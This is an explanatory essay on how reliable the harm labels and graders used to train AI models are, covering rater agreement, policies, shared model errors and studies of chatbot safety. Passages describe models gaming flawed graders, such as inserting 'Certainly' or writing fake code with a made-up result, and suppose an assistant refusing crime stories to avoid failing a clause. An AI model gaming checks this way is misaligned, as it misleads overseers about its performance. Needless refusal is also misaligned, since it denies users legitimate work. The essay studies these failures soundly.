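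These large reductions are probably due in part to turning duties into prohibitions. The original rule on torture required a reply to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new one says that a reply must not promote or condone it. A cake recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it follows the original rule, but it plainly complies with the new one. The rewrites on privacy and freedom of thought make the same change. As with Cisco's harassment policy, the extra agreement may mostly concern ordinary conversations, and it doesn't show that interpreters would agree about a reply that discusses torture.

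The first method often changed a rule's meaning. It turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement to include a safety-promoting "song or rhyme", which suggests that nobody should revise a rule only to increase agreement. Rewrites from reinforcement learning did better, and the seven people accepted all five rewrites from the version trained on every rule.

One model following 12 strategies is also a poor substitute for a panel of different models. The equality rule split the five models on 94% of replies but was among the rules that divided Qwen2.5-32B least, with an entropy of at most 0.03. The torture rule divided Qwen2.5-32B more than nearly any other rule, yet it split the five models on only 24% of replies. A company that tests its rules on a single model could therefore focus on the wrong rules. Cisco avoided this problem by looking for disagreements between several models.

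### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal writers have long debated whether a law should be a precise rule or a broad standard. A precise rule for the story about the stolen coat might allow no more than two steps of any theft. Raters could count the steps and would usually agree, but the rule would reject a comic story with five useless steps and allow one that describes a working method in a single sentence. The standard "no usable instructions" handles both stories better, but raters have to decide what counts as usable.

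He et al. and Dong et al. give similar reasons for leaving some laws broad. Legislators can't foresee every technology or circumstance, and a broad standard lets judges adapt. Vague wording can also help a law pass, because people who disagree about details can each support their own reading of it. But citizens may not know what a vague law requires, and officials can enforce it selectively. American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague, and He et al. suggest that people writing AI constitutions could similarly drop vague principles, such as an instruction to choose the "most acceptable" response.

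Dong and colleagues tested the argument about compromise on two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This evidence is preliminary because the researchers used language models to simulate the raters who measured ambiguity. Still, it leaves adaptability as the better argument for broad standards.

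How well a broad standard works depends on who can correct a bad interpretation. Judges generally have to follow earlier rulings, higher courts review their decisions, and some laws take priority over others. He et al. argue that vague rules are riskier for AI because training from written principles has no comparable safeguards. Buyl et al. add that legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, while a deployed model can repeat the same questionable judgment across millions of conversations. A policy can include similar safeguards by recording a ruling on each disputed case, as Cisco's does, or by stating which clause takes priority when two conflict.

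Buyl and colleagues point out that more specific principles conflict less often but leave more cases in which no principle applies. Adding principles to fill those gaps is likely to create new conflicts. For instance, a clause about removing security tags doesn't help a rater judge a story about copying a hotel key card. A company could write a clause for every method of theft, but each one might conflict with its permission for crime fiction.

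## When raters agree and are wrong

Raters who followed a policy of labeling every reply harmless would agree perfectly. If 2% of replies were harmful, their labels would be 98% accurate but would miss every harmful reply. Kappa would be undefined, so it couldn't be used to detect the problem.

Raters can agree on a wrong label when the written policy is flawed. For example, a clause might pass any reply that includes a safety warning. Raters would apply it consistently and pass dangerous instructions that end with "be careful".

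Reliability still matters, because two raters who give the same reply different labels can't both be right. Suppose every reply has a correct label and two raters agree on a share A of them. Exactly one of the two is right on each of the others, so their average accuracy must lie between

(1 − A) / 2 and (1 + A) / 2

In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people who went by their feelings agreed 73.9% of the time, so their accuracy could have averaged at most 87%. People with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, which raises the maximum to 97% but lowers the minimum from 13% to 3%, because raters who agree more often can also be wrong together more often. Agreement can therefore prove that many labels are wrong when it is low, but it can't prove that labels are right.

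A single rater can also be consistent and wrong. For example, a grader that always preferred the first reply it read would repeat its judgments perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model graders and found that two, both in commercial use, repeated their own judgments very consistently (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but were severely biased towards replies in a particular position.

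### Three raters with and without a policy

Suppose a company asks three people for their overall impressions. Each labels 85% of replies correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

The majority is right when at least two of the three are right:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939

Three other people apply a written policy that gives the wrong label for 12% of replies. Each of them also misapplies it on 2% of replies, independently of the others. Two of them agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.1%, of replies. One of them is right after correctly applying the policy where it is right, or after misapplying it where it is wrong:

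0.88 × 0.98 + 0.12 × 0.02 = 0.865

The majority follows the policy on 99.9% of replies, so it is right on 87.9%.

| | Overall impressions | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 74.5% | 96.1% |
| All three raters agree | 61.8% | 94.1% |
| One rater is right | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| The majority is right | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| A unanimous label is right | 99.5% | 88.0% |

If the company collects only one label per reply, the policy is slightly more accurate. With three labels, impressions are more accurate by six percentage points, because a majority vote removes most independent mistakes but not the policy's mistakes. Nine impression raters would reach 99.4%, but policy raters would not exceed 88% however many the company used. To match three impression raters, the policy would have to be wrong on less than 6% of replies.

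A company that has only the labels can calculate the first two rows of the table, and both favour the policy.

The example favors the impression raters because it assumes their intuitions are independent, which is unlikely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters working under the same conditions and seeing the same material can shift in the same direction. For instance, they might all find swearing more alarming than a politely worded fraud. Suppose the raters share an intuition that is wrong on some replies, and each departs from it at random just often enough to stay 85% accurate.

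| Replies on which the shared intuition is wrong | Two raters agree | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.5% | 93.9% |
| 5% | 80.2% | 91.9% |
| 10% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 12% | 92.4% | 87.7% |

As the shared bias grows, the raters agree more and their majority label becomes less accurate, even though no individual's accuracy changes. Their advantage over the policy raters disappears when the shared intuition is wrong on just under 12% of replies. Which method is better in practice depends on how many errors raters share under each, which agreement figures don't measure.

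### Random and systematic errors in training

A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so random mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer reply a to reply b, but one label in five is flipped by accident. The share of labels favouring a falls to 74%, and the best-fitting gap between the model's scores for the two replies falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. The model still learns that a is better. If the raters instead share a rule that wrongly favours b, the model learns the wrong order, and more of their labels make it more confident in that order.

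*Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a grader's error as random if it depends only on whether the reply is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the reply, such as its format or a keyword. Suppose a grader randomly passes a share f of bad replies and fails a share g of good ones. Good replies then get an average reward of 1 − g and bad ones get f, so good replies still get more as long as f + g is below 1. Training slows down but continues in the right direction. Systematic errors can send it in the wrong direction, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

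Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, made the same distinction for text classifiers. They generated 3,000 artificial examples with known correct labels, then added mistakes to the labels to imitate a human annotator. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples with the flawed labels and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the flawed labels and once against the correct ones.

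When one simulated annotator made random mistakes, the network scored better against the correct labels than against the annotator's. It had filtered out much of the noise, even when kappa was very low. The other simulated annotator overused the rarest of five labels. The network learned to do the same, so at lower values of kappa it scored better against the flawed labels than against the correct ones. When the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above the usual standard of 0.8.

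Errors are harder to detect when raters share a bad rule than in the case Reidsma and Carletta simulated. In their simulation, two annotators overused a label on different examples, which lowered kappa and gave some warning. Raters who follow the same bad clause mislabel the same replies, so kappa stays high. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in the items on which annotators disagree, but this would miss a mistake that every rater makes.

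Recent experiments on reward models mostly support the distinction. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some of them. Swapping 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of the two replies halved when about 16% were swapped for a small model, and 33% for a larger one.

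Wu then swapped 30% of the labels in two targeted ways. Swapping labels on the closest pairs erased nearly everything the reward models had learned, and the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences. The smaller model reversed only 23% when the swaps were on the clearest pairs. Both patterns are systematic, so the damage also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. This counts against written policies if, as seems likely, they are wrong mostly about borderline replies.

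Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a consistent shift in raters' scores barely affected reward models. This is probably because a rater who marks everything one point too low still puts most replies in the right order. A mistaken policy clause can change that order because it lowers the scores of some replies and not others.

The consequences can be worse in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own replies and can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums with decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the grader. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

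Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were close to correct, it was soon accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word and still did most sums correctly. When it accepted any answer containing "python", they learned to write imitation code with a made-up result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The grader's initial error rate didn't predict which of these would happen.

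Sums are much simpler than judgments of harm, but a clause that passes any reply with a warning would be the same kind of error. An assistant could learn to pass by adding a warning to dangerous instructions. Wrongly failing harmless replies might also do more damage than it did with sums, where the models lost nothing by avoiding one format. If a clause wrongly failed crime stories, an assistant could avoid failing by refusing to write them, and users would lose stories they wanted.

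### Graders and clinicians

In his study of medical chatbots, Afrasyab also compared the model graders with clinicians. He removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and gave the shortened conversations to four chatbots. An appropriate reply would acknowledge that information was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four model graders, one from each chatbot's provider, judged all 200 replies by that criterion. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, then judged 50 of the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them or what the graders had decided.

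The stricter clinician found 52% of the replies appropriate and the other found 70%. The four graders found between 66% and 84% appropriate. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

Pooling the graders' votes didn't improve agreement with the clinicians. The table compares several ways of using the votes.

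| How a reply counts as appropriate | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 says so | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.3 says so | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of four graders say so | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| All four graders say so | 0.56 | 0.38 |

With only 50 replies, the margins of error overlap heavily, so the ranking of methods isn't reliable. Requiring all four votes probably helped with the stricter clinician because it made the panel stricter, but it didn't help with the more lenient one.

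All four graders passed 31 of the replies. The stricter clinician agreed with about 74% of these passes and the more lenient one with about 84%, so even unanimous graders often disagreed with a clinician.

Afrasyab also checked whether each shortened message lacked information needed for an answer. When information was missing, the graders were unanimous 88% of the time, but their pass rate was 27 percentage points higher than that of the majority of the three human raters. When a chatbot could still answer the message, the graders were unanimous 65% of the time and the gap was 14 points. The graders therefore agreed with each other more often where they differed more from the human raters. This evidence is only suggestive, because Afrasyab classified the messages himself and was one of the three raters.

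The clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the replies (kappa 0.47). One may have wanted the chatbot to ask before giving advice, while the other accepted conditional advice that acknowledged the uncertainty. Both standards are defensible, so the graders were lenient by one doctor's standard but not necessarily wrong.

### Errors shared by different models

A developer might hope that graders from different companies would make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by having models choose the better of two replies and counting an error whenever a model's choice differed from the dataset's label. They converted the average correlation between two graders' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent graders:

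effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three graders and a correlation of 0.6, this gives 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4. The table shows results for 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Graders | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65% |
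| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68% |
| These 11 together | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71% |

The three leading models came from different companies but made the most similar errors. Their majority vote was no more accurate than the average model alone. Adding weaker models made the panel more diverse, but the majority vote of all 11 only matched the average accuracy of the three leading models.

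Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the dataset, since a label could be wrong when three strong models all disagree with it. On another dataset, RewardBench, the same three models were about 92% accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If 4% of the labels in such a dataset were wrong and each model independently misjudged 4% of pairs, each model would appear to be about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, even though their real errors were unrelated.

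Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the small models. But small models make many more errors of their own, so this doesn't rule out the problem for leading models.

Results from other tasks suggest that models do share real errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating numerical quantities. Their errors on the same questions correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the effect of extreme answers, and models from the same family weren't noticeably more alike than models from different families. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possible mistakes, but removing those questions made little difference.

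Forecasts can be checked against what later happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because unlikely events surprise everyone, but that applies to human forecasters too.

A vote can also do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option. The majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. A company could use the best model instead, but it would need trusted answers to identify it.

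Shared errors also limit what one model can learn from another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones and found larger gains when the two models' errors were less alike. Differences in accuracy explained much of this relationship, but a weaker correlation between error similarity and gains (−0.35) remained after controlling for accuracy.

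These studies didn't give the models a long harm policy. A good policy might remove some shared errors by settling questions that models tend to get wrong, but one with mistakes of its own would add to those errors.

### Checking labels against their own policy

Validation is circular when the reference labels come from the same policy as the labels under test. In the example with three raters, suppose a senior reviewer produces the reference labels by applying the policy perfectly. The majority of the policy raters would score 99.9%. The majority of the impression raters would score only 83%, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated to the policy's:

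0.939 × 0.88 + 0.061 × 0.12 = 0.834

The policy raters judge actual harmfulness correctly 87.9% of the time, and the impression raters do so 93.9% of the time. The check would therefore favour the less accurate labels.

Such a check shows whether raters have learned the policy, but it can't find mistakes in the policy itself. DeepMind's classifier test for Sparrow had the same limitation.

Circularity can also be accidental. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) warns that scores may be inflated when the same model, or a similar one, both writes and judges a text. In the medical study, GPT-5.5 labelled 14% of its own replies unsafe, while the other three graders labelled an average of 30% of them unsafe. Part of that gap arises because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every chatbot, but about 11 of the 16 percentage points remained after Afrasyab adjusted for this.

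Revising a policy only to raise agreement creates a similar problem. He and colleagues define the best set of rules as the one that minimises

greatest disagreement in any case + λ × penalty

where the penalty can cover such things as length or distance from the original text, and λ sets how much it counts. The policy that labels everything harmless has no disagreement in any case, so only the penalty counts against it. In their experiment the penalty was based on the number of characters changed, which is a weak safeguard because adding the word "not" can reverse a rule. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intent.

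A team that reviews only disagreements will miss most of the policy's mistakes. In the three-rater example, the policy raters are unanimous on 94% of the replies that the policy gets wrong, so the team would never review them. Disagreements can still point to gaps in a policy, as they did for Berlin and Swanda at Cisco.

### Experts, outcomes and test cases

To find mistakes that all the raters share, a company needs evidence that doesn't come from the policy. One source is blind review, in which experts judge replies without seeing the existing labels. The sample should include replies on which the raters agreed. If the experts disagreed with 24 of 200 unanimous labels, the estimated error rate would be 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 17%. That would show a serious problem, although finding missed harms would take a larger sample if harmful replies were rare.

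Testing a policy requires asking experts whether a reply is dangerous without showing them the policy. The clinicians in the medical study used the same criterion as the graders, so the comparison tested how the graders applied it, not whether it was a good definition of safety. Experts who haven't seen the policy may still share the biases of their profession, and they will disagree on some replies. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) found that forcing a single correct label on such replies can lead developers to choose a grader that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

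Evidence of real-world harm depends less on anyone's opinion of the reply. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper about AI in education, recommends checking both whether raters agree and whether their labels predict later outcomes. A company could similarly check whether accounts with more conversations labelled as fraud more often turned out to belong to fraudsters. If they didn't, the labels would be missing something important.

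This evidence is hard to collect for individual replies. A thief who learned a method from an assistant is unlikely to report it, and might have found the method elsewhere. Serious harms may also be too rare to measure. If the company blocks a reply, nobody can observe what it would have led to, so outcomes are better evidence of harms that raters missed than of harmless replies they wrongly flagged. Reversals on appeal are easier to count, but they show only that another reviewer decided differently.

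A company can also write test cases in which the policy's wording and its purpose lead to different answers. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) used this design with everyday rules, including a restaurant's ban on dogs meant to keep noisy pets from disturbing customers. The last column applies the design to a clause against step-by-step instructions for theft.

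| | The restaurant's ban on dogs | A clause against step-by-step theft instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the wording and the purpose | A customer brings an unruly dog | A reply gives a numbered, working method |
| Breaks only the wording | A blind customer brings a guide dog | A comic story lists steps that couldn't work |
| Breaks only the purpose | A customer brings a badly behaved monkey | A reply gives a working method in one sentence |
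| Breaks neither | Colleagues meet for dinner | In a story, the security tag simply comes off |

Both wording and purpose affected the judgments of the 115 people and four models in the first experiment. Both groups gave the wording less weight in new cases than in ones already published online, which suggests that the models weren't just repeating answers they had seen. Two of the models' answers varied much less than people's did, even after the researchers adjusted a setting that controls randomness. This greater consistency doesn't show that those models understood the rules better.

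The two middle rows are the useful ones for checking a harmlessness policy. If raters unanimously flag the comic story and pass the one-sentence method, they are applying the clause reliably, but the clause is failing at its purpose. Because the company wrote these cases to be difficult, you can't tell from them how often the clause fails in ordinary use. Somebody also has to say what the clause's purpose is, and if that person is wrong about which replies are dangerous, raters can pass every test and still mislabel harmful replies.

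## When disagreement carries information

A shopkeeper and a novelist could both carefully read the story about the stolen coat and still label it differently, because the shopkeeper has lost stock to thieves. A third annotator might choose the shopkeeper's label only because they misread the story.

Oesterling and colleagues argue that the cause of a disagreement determines the remedy. Annotators who misunderstand the task need better instructions, and an ambiguous policy needs clearer wording. If people hold different values, neither remedy works, and somebody has to decide how the labels should reflect those values.

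### Separating error from real differences

Researchers can estimate a person's inconsistency by asking them to label the same item twice. In an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, people changed their own labels about 70% as often as two people disagreed, so stable differences between people may explain only about 30% of the disagreement.

On a scale with many close steps, two sets of labels can disagree often even when the judgments behind them are similar. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an annotator classified 232 camera images by visibility, then did it again three months later and changed 54% of the labels. But of the images that received a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of the original.

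Annotators are also hard to divide into good and bad. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that most people rated the harm of requests on the same theme more consistently than chance would predict. Consistency varied gradually from person to person, so there was no separate group of careless raters to remove.

Collecting many labels per item helps to rule out slips as the cause of disagreement. Suppose everyone thinks a reply is harmless but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. Three raters would split two to one on about 14% of such replies. If 30% of people sincerely think a reply is harmful, three raters would split 63% of the time. Since both causes can split a vote, a single split is weak evidence of what caused it. With 100 raters, slips would produce about five "harmful" labels and almost never more than 12, while the sincere minority would produce about 30.

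Accidental labeling errors should also be spread fairly evenly across groups of raters. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) check this by repeatedly shuffling the raters' demographic details. If the members of a real group agree with each other more than the members of nearly all the shuffled groups do, chance is an unlikely explanation. But one group may still have misunderstood a question more often than another. Demographic groups can also be the wrong ones to compare. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) traces disagreement among experts to their different normative frameworks rather than to demographics.

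Asking annotators to explain their labels can reveal reasons for disagreement that a vote doesn't record. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators reviewed their disagreements about toxic comments and classed them as errors, subjective differences or compatible answers. Their original answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had interpreted a comment differently.

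*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive, for which annotators had highlighted the words that led to their labels. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words. These pairs had probably noticed the same thing and applied different thresholds, although two careless annotators might also both highlight an obvious slur.

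People often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, so their explanations are of limited use. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who gave the same reason were not clearly more likely to agree (p = 0.055). Annotators who kept going back and forth between two replies disagreed more often, which suggests they were undecided.

### One conversation, 104 raters

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) applied several of these methods to chatbot safety. They started with conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the most studied part of the dataset, 123 people in the US each judged the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" label. The researchers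 aimed for equal numbers of people in each combination of age and race.

They then removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters labelled conversations unsafe 33% of the time. A related analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), lists unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one of the warning signs that prompted a manual check. Without that check, removing frequent dissenters could exclude raters who sincerely hold minority views along with careless ones.

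In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters. At those rates, three White raters would label it unsafe by majority vote about 30% of the time, compared with 78% for three Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence explains the gap. This is plausible, but they chose the conversation as an illustration, and with only 25 White and 23 Black raters, chance alone could produce a gap this large in a few of the 350 conversations.

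In a larger set of 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender made a clear difference on its own, but some combinations of the two did. The estimated odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 53.5% lower for East Asian women than for White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem.

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured whether members of a group agreed more with each other than with people outside it. They divided agreement within the group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, by a similar measure of agreement with people outside the group. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group shares an outlook.

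| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Theirs was the only ratio that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the group had only nine members. Agreement was low even within the most cohesive groups, so using a separate label for each group instead of one majority label would still hide most of the disagreement.

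More recent evidence also suggests that demographics explain little of the variation in ratings. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the US use their own values to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests on a scale from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings. But demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%.

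Some of the disagreement in DICES was error. Oesterling and colleagues used each person's labels to infer simple rules, such as "unsafe if the reply has both of these features", and compared them with rules inferred from expert labels. Some people flagged conversations because the user was offensive, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful claim, or when it asked friendly questions about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover those replies, so better training alone wouldn't settle how to label them. The rules are only approximations, and the study doesn't estimate how much of the disagreement came from each cause.

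### Harms that disabled people see differently

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied model replies that could harm disabled people. The Microsoft researchers developed 12 categories of harm with disabled contributors, who could veto any category they didn't recognise as meaningful. Three models then answered 175 prompts, many of them everyday questions. One was how a blind person could cook an egg, and it would be dangerous for a reply to suggest touching the hot pan.

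Four annotators, whose combined experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, rated how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.632, just below Krippendorff's limit for tentative conclusions. The annotators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories in almost the same order, which means that much of the disagreement was about how severe the harm had to be for a given rating. Each annotator gave their highest ratings to categories close to their own experience.

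Agreement was much lower on the replies. Two annotators labelled each of the 525 replies harmful or safe, and average kappa was 0.31. Kappa was 0.18 for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant, and 0.09 for pity, which also covers glorifying disabled people. These two figures are imprecise because each comes from about 30 replies. The annotators had rated the erasure prompts among the most harmful, so they seem to have agreed that erasure is serious but not on which replies showed it.

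Kim and colleagues argue that the disagreement about these harms reflects real differences of opinion within the disability community rather than vague guidelines. Their evidence is that the same guidelines produced much better agreement on physical harm and stereotyping. But guidelines can be clear about physical danger and still be vague about pity. Asking the annotators to label the replies again and explain their answers would have been a better test.

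The annotators disagreed on 143 replies, and a fifth person judged 57 of these harmful. The measured harm rate then rose from 17.5% to 23.6%, partly because the first figure excludes disputed replies. The published counts can also be used to calculate the harm rate under two other rules for handling them.

| Treatment of the 143 disputed replies | Share of replies counted as harmful |
|---|---|
| Count them all as safe | 12.8% |
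| Leave them out | 17.5% |
| Use the fifth person's decision | 23.6% |
| Count them all as harmful | 40.0% |

Leaving out disputed replies would have discarded 57 of the 124 finally labelled harmful. The overall harm rate of 23.6% may still be too low, because the adjudicator was an expert in testing AI systems but had no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators with relevant experience. The three models ranked in the same order with or without the disputed replies, so the labels may be good enough to compare models even though the overall harm rate is uncertain.

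### The case for keeping disagreement

A majority vote can erase the judgment of the people a reply affects most. Suppose a certain kind of reply harms a group that makes up one in ten raters, and everyone in that group flags such replies but nobody else does. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would flag them less than 3% of the time, and a majority of five less than 1%. Adding raters makes this worse because it filters out the group's judgment in the same way that it filters out rare independent mistakes.

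Two raters would still agree on 82% of these replies. If the company wrote a policy that left out this harm and every rater followed it, agreement would rise to 100% and the labels would no longer show the group's objection. The previous section's examples of shared error work the same way, but here some raters knew about the problem before the policy removed their answers.

Automated systems can share this kind of fault. Stranisci and colleagues found that two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed fairly well (kappa 0.60), but both flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.5 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people. Two students checked a sample weighted towards disputed sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the study's three safety classifiers flagged. Deferring to any single flag therefore doesn't always protect a minority, because too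 much flagging can remove text about that minority.

### The reply from supporters of written policies

A deployed system has to either block a reply or allow it, even when 30% of raters object, and any threshold for blocking is itself a rule. Röttger and colleagues point out that a company may need a model to follow one specified policy even when other policies would be just as reasonable.

The experiment by Li and colleagues on 150 requests gives some support for systems that treat users differently. When GPT-4.1 was given examples of a person's own ratings instead of average ratings, its average prediction error for that person fell from 25.4 to 19.6 points out of 100. Some of the gain may come from adjusting for people who give high scores generally. Personal settings also make more sense for swearing than for theft instructions, because the victim of a theft isn't the user.

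A second argument is that people can read and challenge a written belief. An average of impressions also favours some beliefs over others, but it gives people no written statement to challenge. Anthropic's early dataset left harm undefined, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in its harmlessness prompts than in its helpfulness prompts. They also found that training on the dataset could make models refuse harmless requests more often for some demographic groups than for others, although no written rule required this.

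Crowd majorities can also overlook harms that specialists recognise. In DICES, the crowd majority and a safety expert disagreed on 34% of conversations. Only the expert called the conversation unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. The experts came from the team that writes rater guidelines, so the crowd may have missed violations or may have rejected the experts' standard.

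Röttger and colleagues accept that written guidelines can also disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people don't help to write them. When marginalised people do help, a policy can protect them better than a vote, because every rater has to apply a clause that only a minority would have thought of. Writing the clause still means taking sides within the group, since its members can disagree with each other, as the low agreement on pity among people who all had experience of disability shows.

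### Designs that use both

A company can collect overall impressions first, find the cases people disagree on, and write a ruling on each. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a broad pool of raters, then using the results to choose a smaller pool that includes the groups whose views differ.

Having many raters label every conversation from the start is expensive. The median rater in DICES took 120 seconds per conversation, so 104 raters would need about 1,200 hours for 350 conversations, compared with 35 hours for three raters. At the $15 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, that would cost about $18,000 instead of $525. Using ten raters for every conversation, and the other 94 only for the 70 most disputed ones, would take about 340 hours. But ten randomly chosen raters would have a 35% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the pool, so the company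 would have to recruit members of such groups deliberately.

Some rulings can allow more than one answer. Kim and colleagues propose separating harms that a model should never cause from those that depend on community norms and preferences. For example, a policy could prohibit all chatbots from telling a blind user to touch a hot pan, but let disability organisations choose the terminology for their own chatbots. Qwen3Guard has a comparable third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or policy.

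Another design is to store the distribution of raters' impressions alongside the policy label. If the policy allows a reply that most Black raters call unsafe, the policy may be missing a clause. If it prohibits a reply that hardly anyone finds harmful, the clause may be too broad, or only experts may recognize the danger. Keeping both also lets the company revise its policy without asking the raters again.

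Measured gains from training models on disagreement are modest. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tested two alternatives to majority labels: training on the spread of labels and predicting each annotator's label separately. Neither improved accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive. The only gain was that one model was appropriately uncertain about those posts. Better uncertainty estimates could still help a company decide which cases to send to a human reviewer.

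Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules inferred from minority groups' labels to those inferred from the majority's. This would catch harms missed by a majority vote. But their rules can only make a reply more likely to count as unsafe, so wrong flags would add up, as they do when a developer merges many clauses. The combined rules also couldn't reflect a minority's objection that the majority flags too much, which may be happening with sentences about transgender people.
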